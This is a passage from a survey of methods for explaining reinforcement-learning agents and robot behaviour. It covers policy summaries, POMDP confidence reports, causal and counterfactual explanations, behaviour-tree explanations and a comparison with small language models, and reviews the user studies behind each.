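| Corridor blocked | Carrying a parcel | Battery low | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | turn back |
| yes | yes | yes | turn back |
| yes | no | yes | turn back |
| no | yes | yes | turn back |
| no | no | yes | turn back |
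| yes | no | no | wait |
| no | yes | no | forward |
| no | no | no | forward |

The first two rows differ only in the battery, so the battery makes no difference there, and they merge into "blocked and carrying". The four rows with a low battery cover every combination of the other two predicates, so they merge into "battery low". The robot can then answer with three conditions instead of fifteen yes-or-no values: "I turn back when the corridor is blocked and I am carrying a parcel, or when my battery is low." If the robot is waiting behind a cart without a parcel and someone asks why it didn't turn back, the program compares the current row with this formula and reports that the robot was not carrying a parcel and its battery was not low.

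Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on controllers that used hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and reinforcement learning with a neural network. The system needs only examples of states and actions, so the controller's internal design doesn't matter much.

The same feature makes its answers weaker as explanations. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) object that the method describes what an agent does but not why, because it reports which predicates occur together with which actions. Suppose a cart always stands beside the lift in corridor B, and the programmer wrote a predicate for "beside the lift" but none for "blocked". The method would print "I turn back when I am beside the lift." This fits every line of the log, but the robot would drive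 past the lift if someone moved the cart. Debrief would have revealed the mistake because it reran the simulated pilot's decisions with details removed.

### Telling a teammate how sure the robot is

So far the agent has known its own state, but a robot with imperfect sensors has to estimate it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends a Markov decision process with the observations the robot may receive and how likely each is in each state. The robot's belief assigns a probability to every possible state, and the robot updates it with each observation. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote templates for each part of such a model, which a simulated robot uses to explain itself as it scouts buildings ahead of a human teammate.

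| Part of the model | What the sentence reports |
|---|---|
| Action | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | The robot is 67% confident of this |
| Outcome probabilities | The chance of injury without protective gear is 33% |
| Observation | The sensors have found traces of chemicals |
| Sensor reliability | The image processing misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Rewards | The gear will slow the teammate down a little |

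The program calculates the chance of injury by multiplying the probability of each possible state by the chance of injury in that state, then adding the results. If the robot assigns a 33% probability to there being chemicals in the building, and chemicals always injure an unprotected person, the chance of injury is 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 1 = 33%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether such sentences help people act. In an online game, each participant searched eight buildings in each of three missions. Putting on protective gear took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off, but entering a dangerous building without it meant death and starting again. Half of the robots were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Every robot gave its verdict on each building, and some added readings from two sensors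 (chemical detector and camera), readings from three (a microphone as well) or a confidence level. Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people and analysed data from 202. The results for the robot with the faulty camera were:

| Message | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Missions completed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 52.2% | 71.9% |
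| With two sensors | 4.28 | 4.46 | 43.0% | 74.0% |
| With three sensors | 6.07 | 5.71 | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| With confidence level | 6.15 | 5.51 | 97.0% | 91.9% |

Explanations that gave two sensor readings were no better than those that gave none, because a teammate who distrusts the camera still can't tell whether a gunman is inside. A microphone that picks up hostile talk resolves the doubt, as does a low confidence level, which the robot reports when its sensors disagree. When the robot was always right, the explanations had no significant effect on any measure.

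These effects are large, but the study's design makes them less certain than they look. The recruitment numbers show that the first two kinds of message ran in a first round and the other two in a second, so the main comparison is between people who took part at different times. Wang and colleagues also removed a sentence of advice about gear from the later messages, and the 18 people with incomplete data were all in groups that received explanations. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain a rise from about half of missions to nearly all.

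Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in the flawless one, which averaged 6.46. People also made better decisions, so they must often have recognised when not to rely on the faulty robot, even though they trusted it more. The scores for understanding are more doubtful, because people who saw only a confidence level felt that they understood how the robot decided, although a percentage gives no information about that or about which part is faulty.

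The program also could not choose what was worth mentioning, as Sequeira and Gervasio point out. The experimenters decided which parts of the model each robot would report, and that choice determined whether the explanation was useful.

### Simulating the action not taken

Students had asked Khan's program why their own choice was worse. Van der Waa and colleagues built a method for answering such questions. The alternative the user asks about, called the foil, can be a whole course of action, as in "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up?" The agent has never followed this foil, so the program has to simulate it.

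The program first turns the question into a second policy. It adds a bonus to the expected returns of the actions in the question, large enough to make them win. For the delivery robot at the cart, with 11 for turning back and 5.5 for waiting, any bonus above 5.5 would make it wait. The bonus shrinks as the agent moves away from the situation in the question, by a factor of

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance from the original state and σ sets how far the user's suggestion reaches. At distance σ the bonus has fallen to 37%, and at 3σ it has practically gone, so the agent goes back to its own habits. This makes for a fair comparison. It shows what would happen if the agent took the user's advice and then carried on sensibly.

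Next, the program runs both policies through a model of the environment, which it can learn if none is supplied. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into situations and outcomes that people have already named and marked as good or bad. For the robot, the outcomes might be "detour", "long wait", "on time" and "late". Turning back leads to a detour and an on-time delivery, while waiting most likely leads to a long wait, a detour and a late delivery. The program drops the detour, which both policies share, and fills a template with the rest: "If I turn back, I will deliver on time. If I waited, I would have a long wait and deliver late."

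This answers the question directly and describes consequences, which are relevant to the policy because rewards depend on them. It can still mislead. In its simplest form, the program follows the most probable transition at each step, and the cart has only a 30% chance of moving immediately. The simulation therefore leaves the cart where it is, and the explanation omits the possibility that it will move, which is the only reason to consider waiting. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could keep all the branches, but it would then have more to put into words.

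Van der Waa and colleagues tested people's preferences rather than the method's accuracy. Eighty-two people saw pairs of example explanations for a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and picked the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and they favoured explanations with ample information. The best next move in such a simple grid was mostly obvious, as the researchers note, so explaining a single action added little.

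### Following causes through a graph

A simulation shows which consequences differ but not how an action brings them about. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain how, using an "action influence model", a graph of variables in which each arrow is a causal link labeled with the action that activates it. Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. Building supply depots raises the number of depots, more depots allow more army units, and more units destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings, which earns the agent rewards.

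A person draws the arrows between variables. While the agent trains, the program learns from the agent's experience how strongly each variable affects the next, usually with linear regression. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and mentions only the first and last links of the chain.

For a "why not" question, the program compares two chains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the learned equations, it would have chosen barracks if it had three. The other variables are the same in both cases, so only the number of depots differs. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The template leaves out both depot counts, so the user never learns the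 counterfactual explanation the program computed, that the agent would have built barracks with three depots.

The causal graph describes the game, and the agent's policy may not follow it. Madumal and colleagues therefore tested whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. Equations fitted with linear regression were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft and 83.8% in a pole-balancing task, but only 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions vary continuously. When the equations predict an agent's actions that poorly, they are not a reliable basis for explaining it.

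They also tested simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the agent will do. In a study of 120 people, each participant watched clips of the game, asked questions about them and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, for a maximum of 16. People who had seen causal explanations averaged 10.90. People with no explanations averaged 8.53, only slightly more than the 8 they would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time. A third group saw sentences based on Khan's first template, of the form "this action is likely to increase this variable", and averaged 8.97. The causal explanations did significantly better than either. This version of the template did not choose the fewest terms that justify the action, as Khan's full method does, so the result is weaker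 evidence against the full method than against the template alone.

Both groups that received explanations also saw a diagram, so the gain comes from the text and diagram together. The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues wonder whether the agent was an untrustworthy player, in which case distrust would have been appropriate.

Other researchers have since worked on causal explanation, including for the behaviour trees that control many robots. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues offer a single causal framework for Markov decision processes. They observe that such systems have spread faster than the ability to explain them to non-technical users.

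### A map of the whole policy

Every method so far produces an explanation only in response to a question, but someone deciding whether to use an agent may want to see its general behaviour first. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the policy as a graph in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to the next group. The program first groups states by the action the agent takes in them. It then splits each group on whichever yes/no feature makes the most difference to the expected return, until no remaining feature makes much difference. On invented manufacturing tasks with 32 to about a billion states, the graph grew more slowly than the number of items to be made, although the number of states doubled with each item.

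The nodes had labels such as "b16", which a specialist could look up but most people could not use. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) replaced these labels with sentences. Its system, CAPS, records at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states with a clustering method that forms a tree. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer and broader groups. CAPS picks the level that best balances how well the graph predicts returns, how clearly each group corresponds to one action and how few nodes there are.

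To label a node, CAPS runs the user's predicates on every state in the group and keeps those that are true in more than a fixed fraction of the states. The user has already sorted the predicates into sets of mutually exclusive ones, such as "moving left" and "moving right". CAPS joins predicates from the same set with "or". It joins predicates from different sets with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or".

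Each node also shows the expected number of steps to the end and the probability of failure. For "what if" questions, CAPS looks for critical states, in which the agent strongly favours one action. It forces a different action there, lets the agent continue as usual and reports how the number of steps and the risk of failure change. Because this is an experiment on the agent, it provides better evidence about why the action matters than the node labels do.

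Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right and must first back up the left slope to gain speed. They showed 163 online workers a still from the task and asked which node of the graph matched it. They then gave the workers the correct node and asked what the agent would do next.

| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct next action | Both correct |
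|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's, without wording | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An older type with images, without wording | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS, with sentences | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The detailed results do not support the abstract's figures of 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method. People relying on common sense scored only 3% (first row), since most expect the car to accelerate towards the goal. Only the CAPS graph had wording, so the comparison between graphs does not show whether its grouping helped or whether any readable label would have. Matching a picture of a car on the left slope to a node labelled "on the left slope" also mainly tests reading. The answers about the next action are better evidence, because they show that people could use the graph to predict behaviour they would not have guessed.

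In a second study, university students explored the graphs and asked up to three "what if" questions about each task. Confidence in understanding the Mountain Car agent rose for 48% of them, fell for 18% and stayed the same for the rest. In a simpler grid task, it rose for 29% and fell for 20%. The study had no comparison group, and a fall in confidence isn't necessarily bad, since the student may have been overconfident.

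### Hand-made words and long answers

All these methods calculate which facts matter, but people still have to provide the words.

| Method | What a person supplies |
|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A full model of the task, with readable names for its variables |
| Hayes and Shah | Question patterns, predicates with phrases, and marks on the important variables and functions in the code |
| Wang and colleagues | A full model, and a phrase for each action, observation and goal |
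| van der Waa and colleagues | Named situations and outcomes, with the outcomes marked as good or bad |
| Madumal and colleagues | The arrows of the causal graph |
| Liu and colleagues | Predicates, sorted into sets that exclude each other |

This is much less work than writing MYCIN's rules or Swartout's domain principles, and for a small task it may take only an afternoon. The drawback is that a policy may react to something no predicate describes. If the delivery robot had sped up because of its false 30 m reading, a program with predicates only for "blocked", "carrying" and "battery low" would have had to build its explanation from those three. The explanation could be fluent, and nothing in it or in the program would show that a fourth predicate was missing.

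Adding extra predicates as a precaution makes the logic harder to simplify. Each one doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty predicates allow over a million. Liu and colleagues avoid the standard procedure for finding the shortest formula because its time and memory grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Even the shortest formula may be long. In the worst case, an agent might act exactly when an even number of ten predicates are true. No two combinations could then be merged, and a full explanation would list 512 alternatives with ten conditions each. Real policies are rarely this extreme, but a neural network's decision boundaries need not fall where a few English phrases can describe them.

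Being less strict can shorten the output, but it has its own drawback. Liu and colleagues compared CAPS labels with those from Hayes and Shah's method on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The older method keeps a predicate only if it holds in every state of a group, and for one group it produced no explanation at all. For the same group, the CAPS label was that the pole was standing up and that the "cart is either moving left or right", which means only that the cart is moving, along with an equally broad statement about the cart's position. For another group, the older method's label was "Cart is moving left", which is short and clear but leaves out what the pole is doing.

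Readers may not need the longer version. Van der Waa's respondents said they preferred ample information, but they did not have to use it. Madumal and colleagues included a fourth group whose causal graphs showed the agent's actions in finer detail. That group averaged 10.20 on the prediction test, slightly below the 10.90 for the simpler graphs and not significantly better than no explanation. In the building search, one short sentence about confidence did as well as three sensor reports. People who want to predict an agent or work beside it may do best with very little information, provided it is the right information, while someone who has to repair the agent needs the rest.

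More recent work tries to reduce the manual effort. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses a language model instead of fixed patterns to interpret the user's question, and adds techniques for defining, extending and refining the predicates. It also scores its explanations by how well they represent the agent's data. This approach helps most when the state already consists of meaningful quantities such as speed, position or battery charge. An agent that plays from screen images receives only pixels, so someone has to build a detector for blocked corridors before any of these methods can print "the corridor is blocked".

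## Robots that describe their tasks, explain failures and answer why-not questions, 2016 to 2026

Many working robots follow maps, scripts and trees of actions that engineers wrote, rather than a learned policy. These already contain names such as "the 7400 corridor" or "pick screw", so much of the labelling that was needed to explain computed policies is done before anyone asks a question. An explanation system still has to choose how much to tell each listener and find the reason when the names alone do not contain it.

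### One route, many descriptions

In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) worked with a service robot that accompanies visitors and carries objects through three connected buildings. People wanted different information from its log. The researchers wanted every stretch of a trip, an office worker might wonder why the robot was late, and somebody walking beside it might want only the distance. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined a "verbalization space" with three settings.

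- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, level 2 uses angles, distances and times, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses the names of rooms and corridors.
- **Locality** sets which part of the trip to cover: all of it, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one landmark.
- **Specificity** sets the amount of detail. A general picture has one phrase for the whole trip, a summary has one for each floor, and a detailed narrative has one for each stretch.

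With four levels of abstraction and three of each of the others, every route has 36 possible descriptions. Here are two of them for a trip from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh:

| Setting | For a researcher | For someone accompanying the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Level 4 (names) | Level 2 (distances and times) |
| Locality | Whole route | Seventh floor |
| Specificity | Detailed narrative | General picture |
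| Text | "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor", and so on by lift, bridge, kitchen and the 7400 corridor to office 7416 | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." |

To write these, the program picks the vocabulary, labels each point on the route with names from the map and keeps only the requested part of the route. It then merges neighbouring points with the same label into segments, which leaves seven in the researcher's version. The program fills a template for each segment and joins the results with "then". In effect, the settings let the user control content selection and word choice.

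Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 descriptions for each of 24 random routes. Depending on the abstraction level, detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, summaries 14 to 21 and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries and general pictures are close in length because half of the routes stayed on one floor, and for those routes the two are identical. The settings therefore change the text as intended, but nobody tested whether readers got what they wanted.

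None of the settings would give the office worker a reason. The program receives a route and a map, so it could report that the delivery robot went along corridor B, turned round and took corridor C, but it would not mention the cart. Later narration systems used more of a robot's experience. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, by Zhu, Perera and colleagues, applied verbalization to a humanoid robot in a kitchen. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a language-model system whose narrations also help people analyse failures and recover from them.

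### How many reasons, and in how much detail

The operator of an underwater vehicle cannot see it, and the data it sends back are limited and often unreliable. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built explanations for such operators into MIRIAM, a chat program that runs beside a map of the mission. They had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing, then arranged the expert's reasons in a decision tree. When an operator asks, for example, why the vehicle is spiralling up, the program checks the tree against the mission so far and lists the reasons that fit. It labels each reason as high confidence (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The wording comes from templates because the customers, such as the military and energy companies, prefer fixed phrases.

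This approach works with any vehicle because it uses no information from the vehicle's software. For the same reason, its answers are rationales based on an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour. They are faithful only if the expert understood how the vehicle makes decisions.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues then varied two properties, using terms from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations. Completeness is how many of the possible reasons an explanation gives. Soundness is how much of the underlying model's detail each reason keeps. (An explanation with low soundness in this sense is not false, only less detailed.) For the spiralling vehicle, the three versions tested were:

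| Soundness | Completeness | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 m |
| High | Low | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data |
| Low | High | It is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth |

Twenty-one specialists in underwater vehicles watched three recorded missions, with seven specialists assigned to each version of the explanations. After each mission, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had improved their understanding of how the vehicle works and what it was doing. The short list of reasons averaged 5.86, significantly higher than the detailed list (5.31) or the single detailed reason (5.00). Kulesza and colleagues had found that high soundness and high completeness together worked best, but participants in their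 study needed no special knowledge. The specialists already rated their own understanding of how the vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7, so they probably learned little from the extra detail.

Leaving out reasons had another drawback. In one mission, the most probable reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. People who had seen only one reason saw the program replace it with another, whereas the others had seen both from the start.

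The ratings come from seven people per version, and people can feel better informed when they aren't, as happened in the building search when participants saw only a confidence level. The ranking may also change with experience, since by the third mission the group that received single detailed reasons gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

### Naming what went wrong

A robot that has stopped needs to tell people what to do about it. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) deals with robots that follow action scripts, which are stored procedures with stated conditions. After receiving a command, the robot makes four checks in order, and the first to fail determines the type of failure.

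| Check | Failure type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a script for this action? | Action ignorance | Nobody has taught the robot to walk in a circle |
| Does this person have the authority to order it? | Obligation failure | The speaker has no clearance for the area |
| Do the script's starting conditions hold? | Condition failure | There is an obstacle in the way |
| Does each step return the expected result? | Execution failure | The motors do not engage |

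When a step fails during execution, the robot may detect only the failure itself, so it cannot report whether the motor or something in the room caused it.

The explanation can mention the goal, the action that failed and the reason. Thielstrom and colleagues wrote four templates that combine these differently. If the delivery robot had no second corridor to try, they would give:

| Content | Sentence |
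|---|---|
| Goal and action | I cannot deliver the parcel because I cannot reach the room. |
| Goal and reason | I cannot deliver the parcel because a cart is in the way. |
| Goal, its link to the action, and reason | I cannot deliver the parcel because to deliver something I must reach the room, but a cart is in the way. |
| All of these, with the failed action spelled out | I cannot deliver the parcel because to deliver something I must reach the room, and I cannot reach the room because a cart is in the way. |

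A grammar library generates each English sentence from a logical expression that contains a specific and a general form of the goal, which is why the longer versions include both "the parcel" and "something". The stated reason comes from the check that stopped the robot, so the sentence is faithful as long as the check is correct.

In an online study, 100 people watched four videos, one for each failure type, of a robot that could not "prepare the product". Each person heard explanations from only one template and tried to choose the right remedy from five options. People who heard only the goal and the action chose correctly significantly less often than any other group. The three templates that included a reason did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that stating the link between goal and action helped. It is hardly surprising that including a reason helped,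 since the remedy "I would clear the scale" almost restates the reason "the scale is occupied".

### How a behaviour tree runs

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the controller runs through repeatedly to decide what to do. Suppose the delivery robot used this one:

- Reach room 214 (fallback)
  - Go by corridor B (sequence)
    - Check that the way is clear (condition)
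    - Drive along corridor B (action)
  - Go by corridor C (sequence)
    - Turn back (action)
    - Drive along corridor C (action)

At regular intervals, the controller sends a signal called a tick to the top node, which passes it down. Every node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running. A sequence ticks its children in order, stops at the first one that does not succeed, and returns success only if they all succeed. A fallback also ticks its children in order, but it moves on only when one fails, so it fails only if they all do. A decorator changes what happens to a single child, for example by retrying it up to three times.

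At 10:42:10 the way is clear, so the condition succeeds and the robot drives along corridor B. The driving action returns "running", as do the nodes above it. At 10:42:30 the gap beside the cart is only 0.3 m, so the condition fails, and "Go by corridor B" fails with it. The fallback then ticks "Go by corridor C", and the robot turns back.

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, used behavior trees to answer questions about a mobile robot that collects parts for a gearbox. To answer "What are you doing?", their program puts the name of the running node after "I". To answer "Why are you doing this?", it climbs the tree to the nearest ancestor with a different name, skipping decorators and unnamed nodes, and joins the two names with "in order to". The delivery robot would answer, "I turn back in order to go by corridor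 C." If the user asks for the overall goal, the program gives the name of the top node. If the user asks how, it goes down the tree and lists the named steps.

SHRDLU had climbed its goal tree in the same way fifty years earlier, but a tree built to run a physical robot is more cluttered. The nodes for picking up one screw reach the eighth level of the tree, and they include retry nodes and fallbacks with the same name as their child. Han and colleagues removed these, which left a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. They also let conditions return "running" too, so that the robot can report that it is checking. Checks are practically instant in computer games, where behaviour trees first became popular, but a robot may need time to work out whether it can reach a screw.

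The delivery robot's answer to "why" is faithful to the tree but does not mention the cart. Moving up the tree gives an action's purpose, but its cause is in the neighbouring branch, where a condition failed. Han and colleagues use a separate routine to search that branch when asked about failures. If a fallback has moved on to a later child, the routine finds the earlier child that failed and the node responsible. Their example is "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed." The grammar is rough because the program inserts node names unchanged, and the answer is only as detailed as those names. The delivery robot could report that checking the way had failed, but not that the gap was 0.3 m wide.

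### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

A node's name can also leave people unsure how to help. If a robot reports that it could not detect a screw, the bin may be empty or something may be blocking the camera. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues added "assumption checkers" to the gearbox robot's behaviour tree. These nodes test the assumptions behind an action, such as whether the camera image is up to date. Each checker has a written description, and the researchers placed them in the tree by hand. When an assumption fails, the robot can explain the problem before it attempts the action.

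LeMasurier and colleagues compared three templates:

- The baseline only reports that the robot could not complete its task.
- The reactive template, used after a failure, names the subgoal and the action that failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".
- The proactive template, used before an expected failure, gives the checker's description and then the subgoal the robot will not be able to achieve.

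Each of 186 people watched three videos, and each video had a different template and a different problem. An experimenter had caused the problem by emptying the screw bin, moving the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or putting the caddy (the tray for the parts) out of reach.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
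| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| People who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The answers about the empty bin show how an accurate explanation can mislead. The reactive explanation was accurate, since the robot had been unable to detect a screw. But after hearing it, 52% of people wrongly thought that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with only 5% after the baseline message.

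The study cannot show that explaining early is better, because the proactive template also gave more of the cause. Content evidently affected the timing ratings too, since people rated the timing of the reactive message higher than that of the baseline message, although both came at the same point. Thielstrom's study kept the timing the same and found that people diagnosed failures better when they heard a reason, so content probably accounts for much of the improvement in diagnosis here as well. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a fourth group that hears about the violated assumption only after the failure. Early warning still has a practical advantage, because somebody can refill the bin before the robot wastes time searching it.

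### Searching for what would have changed the decision

Neither the tree-climbing program nor the assumption checkers can answer "Why didn't you do something else?" *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a five-step method for answering such questions. In its main example, a robot leads a memory exercise. It shows a person a sequence of symbols, which the person has to repeat. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the task, and a carer asks why it did that rather than show the sequence again.

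1. **Keep a record.** While the tree runs, the program stores every change in the state, along with what each node returned and which action it chose.
2. **Build a causal model.** The program creates variables for whether each node ran and what it returned, and for action nodes also what they chose. The structure of the tree supplies many of the causal links. For example, the second child of a sequence runs only if the first succeeded, and the second child of a fallback runs only if the first failed. An engineer supplies the rest: which state variables each node reads or changes, and how these affect each other, such as how a user's confusion affects engagement.
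3. **Pose the question.** The program restores the state at the moment of the decision and takes the question in the form "why A and not B?" Here the fact A is "end the task" and the foil B is "repeat the sequence".
4. **Search for changes that produce B.** The program takes a variable that could have influenced the decision, cuts the causal links leading into it and gives it a different value. It then recalculates everything that depends on this variable, running the robot's own decision code where necessary. If the outcome is B, it keeps the change. It tries every single change first, and moves on to pairs and larger combinations only if no single change works.
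5. **Fill the sentence.** In the example, the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search finds that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This gives the sentence "The robot ended the current task because the user's frustration level was 0.8", followed by a second one with the change.

The answer is contrastive, and its second sentence is a counterfactual explanation. The program outputs the reason and the change as formulas, and Love and colleagues wrote the English versions. If the carer then asks why the frustration was 0.8, the program searches further back in the record.

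Trying combinations also finds reasons that Debrief could have missed by removing one feature at a time. In one of Love and colleagues' small examples, a variable is true only if two others are both true, and both are currently false. Changing either one alone has no effect, so the search changes them together and reports both as the reason.

To test the method, Love and colleagues simulated the memory exercise with a tree of 33 nodes and a state of 26 variables. They ran it with a typical user and then with a user who differed in one trait, such as maximum frustration or no memory. At the first point where the robot behaved differently, they asked why and checked whether the explanations included the altered trait. The robot's behaviour differed in 196 of 200 runs, and the explanations included the trait in all 196. The search took half a second on average and at most 1.3 seconds. The method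 also found the altered variable in all 687 usable cases from randomly generated trees.

The score is perfect partly because the search uses the same decision code as the simulated robot and a causal model that matches the simulation's rules. The result shows that the program works, but not that anyone could write an equally accurate causal model of a real person. If a link is missing from the model, the search will miss any explanation that depends on it. The method also assumes that nothing happens at random, but a real robot's sensors are noisy and its actions sometimes fail.

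The search also returned too many explanations to give a listener, about ten per question on average and as many as 37. All of them answer the question, so content selection remains unsolved. The specialists in the underwater study liked hearing several short reasons, but they were choosing only between one and a few. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations, for example by how probable each change is, but have not yet tested the explanations on people.

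### The same question put to a language model

Other researchers have avoided the need for a causal model by giving language models a behaviour tree to explain. Love and colleagues compared their search with this approach. They ran two models on their own computer: phi4, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and deepseek-r1:32b, with 32 billion. The prompt contained descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal links, the full record of the run, and examples of correct explanations. One version asked for a single reason and another for several, with the change that would have produced the foil.

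| Method | Found the altered trait | Explanations naming a variable that does not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Some of the non-existent variables were real ones misnamed, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "CompletionStatus", were hallucinations with no counterpart in the data. Even when the models picked a correct variable, they often gave it the wrong value.

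The share of altered traits found somewhat understates how well the models did. A question can have several correct answers, so a model allowed to give only one may choose a correct reason other than the altered trait. When deepseek-r1:32b gave a single reason, that reason was valid 59% of the time, which is better than 45% but still far too low for a carer to rely on.

The comparison is strong evidence against using small models of this kind in this way, but much weaker evidence about language models in general. Both models are far less capable than the best ones of 2026, and each had to interpret the question, search a long record and trace the causes in a single response. Love and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up the work might help, but they expect hallucinations to persist. However, one model gave 188 explanations with non-existent variables and the other gave 8, which suggests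 that this fault depends heavily on the model.

The two approaches can also be combined. A language model could turn the carer's question into "why A and not B?", the search could find the reasons, and the model or a template could put them into words. The facts would come from the search, so the model would have fewer opportunities to invent a cause.

### A sentence that asks for help

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used a template for another purpose, to get better teaching from people. Their robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table from people who guide it through the movement. The robot has to infer how much people value each of four features: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, its distance from a laptop, and its distance from a person.

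A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was simply not attending to it. Merker and colleagues express this in a formula for the probability of a demonstration τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total for feature i over the movement, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. If βᵢ is 0, the term is 0 for any θᵢ, so the demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ.

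The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it, to infer which features people most likely neglected. It then names a neglected feature using a fixed template: "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]." The person gives more demonstrations that focus on that feature. When learning from all the demonstrations together, the robot gives the new ones a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and does the reverse for the original ones.

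Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was neglecting. The researchers had chosen that feature, so the robot always named the right one, and the study did not test whether it could detect the problem. The quality of the robot's learned behaviour rose by 0.021 after it named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. It fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its movement.

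This small gain also depended on how the demonstrations were weighted. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal weight, learning from those that followed the explanation also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But that weighting was justified only after the robot had named a feature, because otherwise it had no information about what the person was concentrating on. The explanation helped largely by providing that information.

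The explanation also changed how people taught. Most people who received it reported concentrating on the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. But those who received the explanation controlled the other features less closely. When the named feature was the distance to the person, for example, the distance to the laptop varied about three times as much between participants as it did after a plain request. The explanation did not make teaching significantly less demanding. Five participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred the plain request.

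The average distance from the named object hardly changed, apparently because people understood the template in two ways. Some took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than they otherwise would have. Others kept the cup as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

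## Neural networks trained on people's stated reasons, 2017 to 2021

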